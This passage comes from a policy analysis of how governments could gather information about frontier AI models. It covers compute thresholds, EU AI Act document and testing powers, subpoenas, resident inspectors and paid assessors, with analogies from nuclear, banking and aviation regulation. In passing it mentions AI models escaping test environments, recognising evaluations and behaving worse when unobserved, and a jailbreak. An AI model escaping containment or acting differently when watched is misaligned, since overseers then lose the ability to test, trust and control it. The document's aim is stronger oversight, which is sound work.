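The usual argument for exempting smaller developers is that they cannot afford compliance departments, and that heavy duties would protect large ones from competition. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*, the state's legislators made concessions on this point in response to opposition, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the computing threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. Exempting smaller developers may also help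 a regulator with a small staff, which could oversee five companies better than fifty.

The main argument against high thresholds is that training gets more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first required 10²⁶ operations would require 10²⁵ about 27 months later.

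DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows that a strong model can fall well below the EU and American computing thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training by multiplying the parameters active at any one time by the word fragments in the training data, and then by six. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The model still rivaled leading American systems on many benchmarks.

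How much this matters depends on the harm. If the main worry is a developer losing control of a model with unprecedented abilities, a high threshold is reasonable, since those abilities will usually appear first in the largest models. If the worry is someone using a model to make a pathogen, a cheaper model that reaches the same ability two years later is just as dangerous, and more people may be able to obtain it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

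A developer can also stay below the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can have much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computing power. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, but the final version dropped that clause.

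The revenue tests can also miss companies that work only on internal models, because they may have nothing to sell. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. If a company like that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, the three states would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to register or send them summaries of its internal use. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would not fix this, because the July bill requires a company to meet the revenue test as well. Legislators could include such companies by changing "both" to "either" in the bill.

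The bill would also make its thresholds hard to correct. According to the July text on Rep. Trahan's website, the under secretary would have to review them at least every two years, considering advances in algorithms and chips. Those advances are mostly reasons to lower a computing threshold, but the under secretary could only raise it. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold in either direction, and it can also designate individual models, so an outdated threshold matters less.

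### A demand under Article 91

Once the Commission knows about a model, it can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. It could do so, for example, if a developer told the AI Office that one of its commercial models had briefly escaped a test environment, and officials suspected that the company's tests for such escapes were poor.

Officials might begin by talking to the company. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows but does not require the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" before sending a request. A dialogue can save time, because officials often don't know what a company calls its records or which team keeps them. But it also alerts the company to what officials are interested in. They can skip it if speed matters or if they fear that someone will tamper with the files.

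The formal request can cover the documentation that the Act already requires the developer to keep, such as its account of how it trained and tested the model. It can also cover any additional information the Commission needs to assess whether the developer is complying. In this example, that could include logs from the test environment, internal messages about the escape and the results of earlier tests. The Commission's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

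The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not fix the number of days, so officials could ask for existing logs within a week and allow longer for a new analysis.

The developer or its representative must then answer. The developer's lawyers may write the reply, but the developer remains fully responsible if it is incomplete or wrong. Article 91 doesn't require anyone to swear to the answer, and it gives the Commission no right to question the engineers who ran the tests.

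If the developer ignores the request or misleads the Commission, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. It can then impose the fine itself, and the developer has to go to the EU's courts to challenge it. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can test the model directly.

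The demand would be harder to make if the model were a prototype that only employees used. The Commission would need to explain why the Act covered the prototype, and the developer could dispute that before handing anything over. Officials would also need some reason to ask. Kwon and Casper say that for models that never go on sale, European regulators mainly receive the developer's high-level safety framework, not the detailed report that comes with a commercial release.

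### Sworn answers and interviews

Under rule 50.54(f), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require a reactor's operator to send written statements, signed under oath or affirmation, so that it can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the operating license. Its staff must first show that the possible importance of the safety issue justifies the burden, unless the commission is checking compliance with existing requirements. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the commission used the rule to make every US nuclear plant reassess its earthquake and flood hazards.

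The demand works well partly because the operator needs its license. It also lets the regulator ask a whole industry the same question at once without accusing anyone. After a serious incident at one company, an AI regulator could use a similar power to find out whether other companies' models had done something similar.

Companies can still mislead a regulator under oath. In August 2001, after cracks turned up in the nozzles on top of reactors at other plants, the commission used the rule to ask operators about their inspections. FirstEnergy, which operated the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, did not make clear that deposits of boric acid had kept its inspectors from seeing the whole top of the reactor. Commission staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year but, relying partly on the company's answers, let it run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that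 acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the commission.

The regulator could have caught this by asking for the inspection videos along with the written answers. Similarly, an AI regulator can rely more on a sworn statement that a model passed its tests if it also gets the test records and checks some of them.

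The US Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to answer questions under oath, even when it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships, giving them 45 days to reply. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this authority might be useful for tracking AI development. The commission's remit is consumer protection and competition, so it might not cover questions about biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

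The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, powers that go beyond written questions. Hersey (2026), in *UK data watchdog to use new powers*, reported that the regulator can demand technical reports on AI models and summon witnesses. It can make a company commission a report from an approved expert and pay for it. If it suspects a breach of data protection law, it can also require current and former employees to attend an interview.

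Interviews are useful because lawyers polish written answers. An interviewer who hears that a test "did not run as planned" can ask what happened, who decided to carry on and where the logs are. But the British powers cover only personal data, so the regulator could investigate whether a chatbot reveals people's medical records, but not whether it gives accurate advice on growing a virus.

### American subpoenas

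US agencies more often demand documents with an administrative subpoena, which an authorized agency can issue without a judge's approval. A company usually faces no penalty for initially refusing to comply. The agency has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court's order.

The test for enforcing a document demand favors the government, because the agency doesn't need evidence that anyone broke the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said a demand is sufficient if the agency has authority for the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case, the Court added that the agency must have a legitimate purpose, must not already have the information and must have followed the required procedures.

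*Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943) bears directly on the circularity that Kwon and Casper describe. The secretary of labor had subpoenaed a shoe company's payroll records to find out whether it had broken a law on government contractors' wages and hours. The company said the law did not cover the plants in question, but the Supreme Court enforced the subpoena because the secretary had the authority to decide first whether the law covered them. An AI regulator with subpoena power could therefore probably demand a developer's computing records to learn whether a model crossed the threshold, though it would still need to know which company to ask.

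The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary no subpoena power. The largest developers and their outside assessors would have to supply each unredacted assessment report and its supporting materials on request. Those materials could be extensive, but they would include only what the assessors had thought to collect. Smaller frontier developers have no such assessments, so the under secretary would depend on their published documents, their required reports and, for those large enough to need one, an annual audit.

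The federal government has used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to fill this kind of gap. The Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for national defense. Under Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department began requiring developers to report safety test results in January 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent system, in which developers would report every quarter on large training runs, including any planned for the next six months, and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Officials would have learned from these reports which developers to question and what to ask about. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. The Act's information powers were due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed them, and some Republican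 officials and industry groups had disputed their use for AI.

The state frontier laws leave enforcement to attorneys general and specify little about how they should investigate. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no special power to demand documents before suing. Its penalty section, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), provides only for the attorney general to recover fines through a civil action. The attorney general would presumably rely on general powers under the state's Government Code to investigate and issue subpoenas. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2766*, an analysis of a bill on such investigations, outlines those powers. California courts apply much the same test as *Morton Salt*.

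New York's RAISE Act also lets the attorney general sue but doesn't add a power to demand documents. A separate state law allows the attorney general to issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in business. That law would be easier to use against a developer that kept missing reports than against one suspected of a single serious omission. For Illinois, Latham & Watkins mentions no enforcement other than civil suits by the attorney general, so investigators there will probably depend on general powers too.

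General powers may be enough to obtain a document from a cooperative company. They work less well when a developer resists, because its lawyers can dispute whether an old statute covers a new kind of harm. An attorney general can also sue and get documents through the lawsuit, but first needs enough evidence to justify suing.

### Transocean and the Chemical Safety Board

A determined company can delay complying with a subpoena for years, even if it eventually loses. On April 20, 2010, gas escaped from a well beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and exploded. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, sent subpoenas to Transocean, the rig's owner. Transocean refused to comply fully, saying the board had no authority to investigate the accident.

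Transocean made two main arguments. It said Congress had barred the board from investigating marine oil spills that the National Transportation Safety Board could investigate, and that this was one. It also said the board could investigate only releases from a "stationary source," and the Deepwater Horizon was a vessel that could move under its own power.

The government replied that the board was investigating the release of gas and the explosion that killed the workers, not the spill that followed. It also said the rig had been stationary at the relevant time, because its thrusters were holding it over the well and pipes connected it to the seabed.

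The government went to court in 2011. A federal judge in Houston ruled for the board in 2013, and in September 2014, more than four years after the explosion, a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in *United States v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling*. The dissenting judge thought Congress had plainly excluded both the rig and the spill from the board's authority. The board published its final volumes on the accident in April 2016.

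Transocean's case was serious enough to persuade one of the three appeal judges. The difficulty was that the statute was written with chemical plants in mind, and the board had to apply it to a floating rig. The board had to litigate despite *Endicott Johnson*, because Transocean was disputing whether Congress had allowed the investigation at all.

The same kind of dispute could arise in many ways under AI laws. A developer could argue that a model was still a research prototype, that its training run fell just short of 10²⁶ operations, or that an escape without injuries was not a critical safety incident. If the dispute took as long as Transocean's, a regulator that demanded records when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would still have been waiting for the appeal ruling in December 2026, and OpenAI would have replaced the model several times by then.

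Legislators could shorten such fights by stating that the regulator may demand whatever it needs to decide whether the law applies, starting with computing records. They could also require a company to hand over disputed documents while the case continues, on condition that the regulator return them if it loses. This carries some risk for the company, because officials would still remember what they had read. But if the regulator has to wait four years for a ruling, the records it receives may describe a model nobody uses any more.

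## Government inspection and testing of models

Even a regulator that gets every document it asks for learns only about the tests that the developer chose to run and record, so an honest report can still mislead it. Suppose a model can break into a certain type of network in one attempt out of 50. If the developer makes ten attempts, there is an 82% chance that all of them fail, in which case it can truthfully report that the model never succeeded. With 200 attempts, there is a 98% chance of at least one success. Officials with access to the model could make the other 190 attempts themselves.

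The state frontier laws give officials no such access. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Testing a model under Article 92

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the power to test models. Officials could use it if the developer in the earlier example, whose commercial model briefly escaped a test environment, answered the Commission's information request with logs that stop an hour before the escape.

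Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. The Office can test a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. Incomplete logs would probably meet that condition. It can also investigate the risks that a frontier model poses to the EU as a whole, without first requesting documents. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state.

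Legislators intended the risk investigations particularly as a response to warnings from the scientific panel, which has up to 60 members. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The alert must include the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office may investigate without an alert and may decline to act on one.

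A request for access takes much the same form as an information request, but must also include reasons. Before making the request, officials may again hold a structured dialogue, this time about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.

Article 92 is vague about what access the Commission can demand. It mentions APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends questions to another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code." In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) supplied the details. Officials can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also set minimum speeds in the request, so that a developer cannot obstruct the tests by making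 the model answer slowly.

Being able to change a model's internal state helps inspectors because models often recognize when they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal patterns associated with this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Running that experiment requires access to the model's internals, which an official who can only send it prompts does not have.

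The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could see which behaviors worried officials, and might train its next version on the same questions. But developers also use logs to catch people stealing model weights. An evaluator with the same access as an employee and no logs is a security risk, so the Commission would need to keep its own careful records.

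AI Office staff can do the testing, or the Commission can appoint outside experts. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly and find others through an open call. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with developers, so a strict reading of this rule could leave few candidates.

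The developer can object to an expert and ask for more time if it gives reasons, but it cannot veto the evaluation. It could challenge the access decision in the EU's courts. The decision would stay in force unless a judge suspended it, so the developer would have less to gain from a long lawsuit than Transocean did.

The developer has more rights if the Commission moves toward a fine. It gets at least 21 days to submit a written reply to the preliminary findings, which can be up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission must also show the developer the documents behind the findings, with business secrets redacted. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can usually see the unredacted file if they agree to keep it confidential.

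The July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before any of this, as an interim measure, if it has initial evidence of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. Articles 92 and 101 of the Act, the regulation's stated legal basis, do not mention interim measures. A developer might therefore argue that the Commission has given itself a power that legislators did not grant.

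A larger limitation is that Article 92 gives officials access to a model but not to the company that made it. They get no right to enter an office, attend a safety meeting or question an engineer. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, allows both on-site inspections and interviews. Article 92 also gives officials no right to watch a training run. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers purely internal models would arise here too.

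### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation by early December, four months after gaining the power to conduct one. It first sent information requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, they covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Because the Commission must request information under Article 91 before it can test a model for compliance, the requests could be a step toward evaluations.

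On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" that developers got their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall them. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

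The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. Testing there would largely solve the logging problem, since the developer would no longer control the computers. It would also add another place where someone could steal the weights.

Speaking to Soares (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. SaferAI is one of several groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early. If Touzet is right, the Commission does not have long left to set that tone. It is too early to call the Commission timid, however, because it had to wait for answers to its first requests and the unit that oversees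 frontier models is small (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### How bank supervisors work

Under Article 92, officials need some reason to test a model. Bank supervisors examine banks whether or not they suspect anything.

In the United States, teams of examiners monitor each of the largest banks all year, and some examiners work inside the banks. They read internal risk reports, question managers and check samples of loans. Federal law generally requires a full on-site examination of a large bank at least every 12 months. Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 on matters such as capital, management and liquidity, which is a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it. They can also press a bank to change a practice they judge unsafe, even if it breaks no specific rule.

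Bank supervisors keep their ratings and most of their criticisms confidential, and the banks may not publish them either. This makes managers more willing to be frank and prevents a poor rating from starting a run on the bank. An AI supervisor would have a similar reason for secrecy if it found a flaw in a model's safeguards that the developer had not yet fixed.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, argues that governments should supervise AI companies, which means giving officials both powers to gather information and significant discretion over how to regulate. Because that discretion is risky, Wills would limit supervision to cases where no other kind of regulation would achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the risk, and supervision could work. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

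The speed of change in AI supports this conclusion. A law that listed 20 tests to run before every release would soon be out of date, and a law strict enough to cover every possible danger would block many useful models. A supervisor could instead attend the meeting at which a developer decides to let an unreleased model run experiments overnight, and ask for closer monitoring that week.

However, Wills acknowledges that supervisors sometimes have limited accountability. A company that will deal with the same officials for years may give in to an unreasonable demand instead of challenging it. Officials can also be too lenient, and confidentiality makes this hard for the public to notice.

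One reason for leniency is capture, in which officials come to share the outlook of the companies they oversee. In 2009, after the financial crisis, David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, led a review of supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It found that examiners had been too deferential to banks. Capture could be a greater danger in AI because there are so few frontier developers that an official who annoyed one would have few other places to use the same expertise.

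Supervisors can also find a problem without getting the company to fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had criticized the bank's management of liquidity and interest-rate risk, which were both central to its collapse, but depositors did not learn of the warnings in time.

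### Resident inspectors and Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, traditionally at least two at each of more than 50 sites, or over 100 people in total. These resident inspectors typically begin the day by reviewing the control room's logs and any problems workers reported overnight. They talk to the operators, attend the plant's morning meeting and walk around the site. They might then watch a repair or a pump test to see whether workers follow the procedure. Specialists visit to examine subjects that need more expertise.

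The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 50.70 requires a plant's owner to give resident inspectors an office and the same access as regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The EU's July regulation similarly provides employee-level access and restricts logging, but it applies only during an evaluation.

Resident inspectors were working at Davis-Besse while acid was corroding the steel lid of its reactor. FirstEnergy had misled the commission about the lid's condition, but in 2004 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the inspectors had known about boric acid deposits on the lid and about air monitors clogged with the acid. Workers had to change the monitors' filters as often as every other day, instead of about once a month.

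The inspectors did not realize that these signs could mean a serious problem, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have recognized it. They also had less reason to be suspicious because the commission considered Davis-Besse a good performer. The lid was accessible only when the reactor was shut down, normally every two years for refueling.

An inspector at an AI company could make the same mistake more easily. Engineers already knew in 2002 that boric acid corrodes steel, but nobody has comparable experience with frontier models. An inspector might see a strange message from one AI agent to another and not know whether it mattered. The inspector would do better to send it to a central team than to wait until its importance was clear. A team that received such reports from every developer could notice the same oddity at several companies.

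### Voluntary testing in the United States

The federal government already tests some models, but developers choose whether to take part. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, works through voluntary agreements and focuses on national security risks (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that expanded this approach. It told agencies to create a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were to help design classified tests. According to MeriTalk, the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Because the order invites developers to offer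 access before they share a model with those partners, the invitation would not apply to a model that a developer kept to itself.

The administration showed that it could stop a release anyway. About two weeks later, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify withdrawing the models.

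The administration then imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not block only foreign users, so it removed public access worldwide. On June 26, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls completely. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organizations at the White House's request.

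Two months after the order, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but received very different treatment. It asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon. Third Way supports mandatory vetting but argues that the public can trust a decision to clear a model only if officials base it on evidence.

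The Fable 5 episode is also weak evidence that voluntary testing gives the government enough information, because officials reportedly acted on a tip from the head of another company rather than on a problem their own testers had found.

### What evaluators could see under the bills

The three main proposals for mandatory federal review differ most in who would examine a model, and when.

Under the SAFE AI Act, Hashim and colleagues explain, models tested by embedded government evaluators would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew or the resources used to develop them. It could also require meaningful human oversight. Together, these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

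The commerce secretary would be able to issue emergency orders to stop a model almost as soon as the bill became law. But if the evaluators are among the measures that must wait 18 months, the secretary might have nobody inside the company during that time to advise on whether to issue one.

Hashim and colleagues think the approval requirement in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Because approval comes at release, a developer could still use a model internally for months without it.

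The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would give the NSA access to a model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would not necessarily look for signs that a model deceives its overseers or tries to escape their control.

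Representative Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This argument is strongest for cyberattacks and weapons, where a realistic test may depend on classified knowledge. But the NSA would need enough staff to finish within the bill's deadline, after which a developer could go ahead anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another federal proposal with the same kind of deadline, suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

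| Arrangement | Who examines the model | What they could examine | Training and internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Article 92 | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | The model, with up to an employee's level of access | No right to watch training; coverage of purely internal models is open to dispute |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Models before internal or external deployment | Covers internal use; CAISI could also limit the pace of development |
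| MONITOR Act | Private verification organizations | Models that need approval | Approval applies to release |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | The model, plus information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | Review comes after training and before deployment |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies | Models that developers choose to submit | Developer decides |

The SAFE AI Act is the most promising American proposal for finding out about dangerous internal use, because its evaluators would already be on site. They would still need explicit rights to access the developer's weights and logs, which being on site would not give them. Legislators could borrow the EU's list of technical access and the nuclear rule against announcing inspectors. They could also give evaluators access to the schedule of jobs running on the developer's chips, which would let evaluators learn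 of a new training run when it began.

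## Outside assessors chosen and paid by the developer

The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, but most other American plans rely on private outside assessors, whom the developer usually chooses and often pays. An assessor that finds a serious fault may delay a launch and lose the client, and other developers who hear about it may hire someone else.

When a developer chooses its own assessor, the published findings can be too favorable even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five competent firms offer to assess a model, and two of them use methods that tend to make models look safer. If the developer hires one of those two every year, the findings will be skewed in its favor. Refusing a fee doesn't fully solve the problem, because a nonprofit assessor still needs access to models for its research, and a developer can withdraw that access.

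### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the assessor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a different arrangement, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested with the regulator at 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They randomly selected about half of the factories for the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. They assigned auditors to the selected factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second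 year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest factories cut it most.

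The experiment changed several things at once, and the fixed fee was higher than factories normally paid, so it doesn't show that random assignment alone would be enough. Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment in 2015.

Judging an AI model's safety is like rating a bond, in that the assessor has to estimate how likely something is to go wrong. Who pays the assessor seems to affect bond ratings. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to about the same level as Moody's.

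Checking the assessors' work would be harder with AI than in Gujarat, where an engineer could put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that developers don't make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. Two honest assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. A regulator could still check simpler facts, such as whether an assessor ran the tests it listed and read the logs it cited.

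### Boeing's own staff and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. They know the designs well, but they are even closer to the company than a hired auditor, because Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

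The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier versions, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the horizontal tail about four times as far each time it activated, and let it act on a single sensor's reading. On October 29, 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed 189 people. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

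The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not report it to the agency. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without telling the officials responsible how much more powerful the system had become.

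Pressure from managers may help explain the silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in these roles said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Congress kept the system of delegation but changed its rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. The FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and assigns them FAA advisers, and managers face fines for interfering with these employees' work. The FAA must also examine the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating their certification.

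These changes helped, but Boeing still employed the people checking it. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganization had reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determined whom Boeing furloughed first.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license assessors

An independent verification organization (IVO) under the FRONTIER Act would be more independent of the developer than Boeing's representatives were of Boeing, because it would have its own employees and a federal license. However, each of the largest developers would hire its own IVO under the July text.

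To get a license, an applicant would send the under secretary of commerce a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would have developers correct problems, and how its methods would keep up with new models. The under secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Regulations would require IVOs to report where their money comes from. The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to these regulations, which would be due 180 days after the bill became law.

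Once hired, the IVO would have unredacted access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to disclose in its report any material limit on its access.

The IVO would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems. The IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion of the plan, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the government as well.

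If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The bill permits but doesn't require an IVO to report less urgent violations to federal and state attorneys general, so an assessor that wanted to keep its client could stay quiet.

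The threat of losing its license would give an IVO a reason to be strict. According to the July text on Rep. Trahan's website, the under secretary would have to revoke a license if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Other grounds for revocation include a loss of independence and methods that new technology has made obsolete.

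The license matters more because victims could rarely sue the IVO. The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But this immunity would also protect an IVO whose assessment was careless.

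The bill's supporters hope competition will keep assessors rigorous. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing organizations and letting them improve their methods, instead of writing one testing method into law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also likes this flexibility. Both have a point, because any list of tests would quickly go out of date.

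Competition for clients can also make assessors lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers chose which private garage tested their car. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. IVOs would compete similarly if developers could choose among them. The July text sets no minimum length for an IVO's contract and does not require a developer that changes IVOs to explain why.

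The under secretary's power to order extra assessments could work like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, because one permitted purpose is to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding. If the under secretary used this power on a random sample of reports and required a different IVO for the second assessment, lenient IVOs would risk being exposed.

### Trahan's revision, Illinois and California

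Rep. Trahan's November outline would have the government assign assessors to developers, so a developer could no longer choose a lenient one. Who paid the assessor and who decided whether to renew the contract would still matter a good deal. In Gujarat, the researchers took both the choice of auditor and the payment away from the factory, and also checked the auditors' work.

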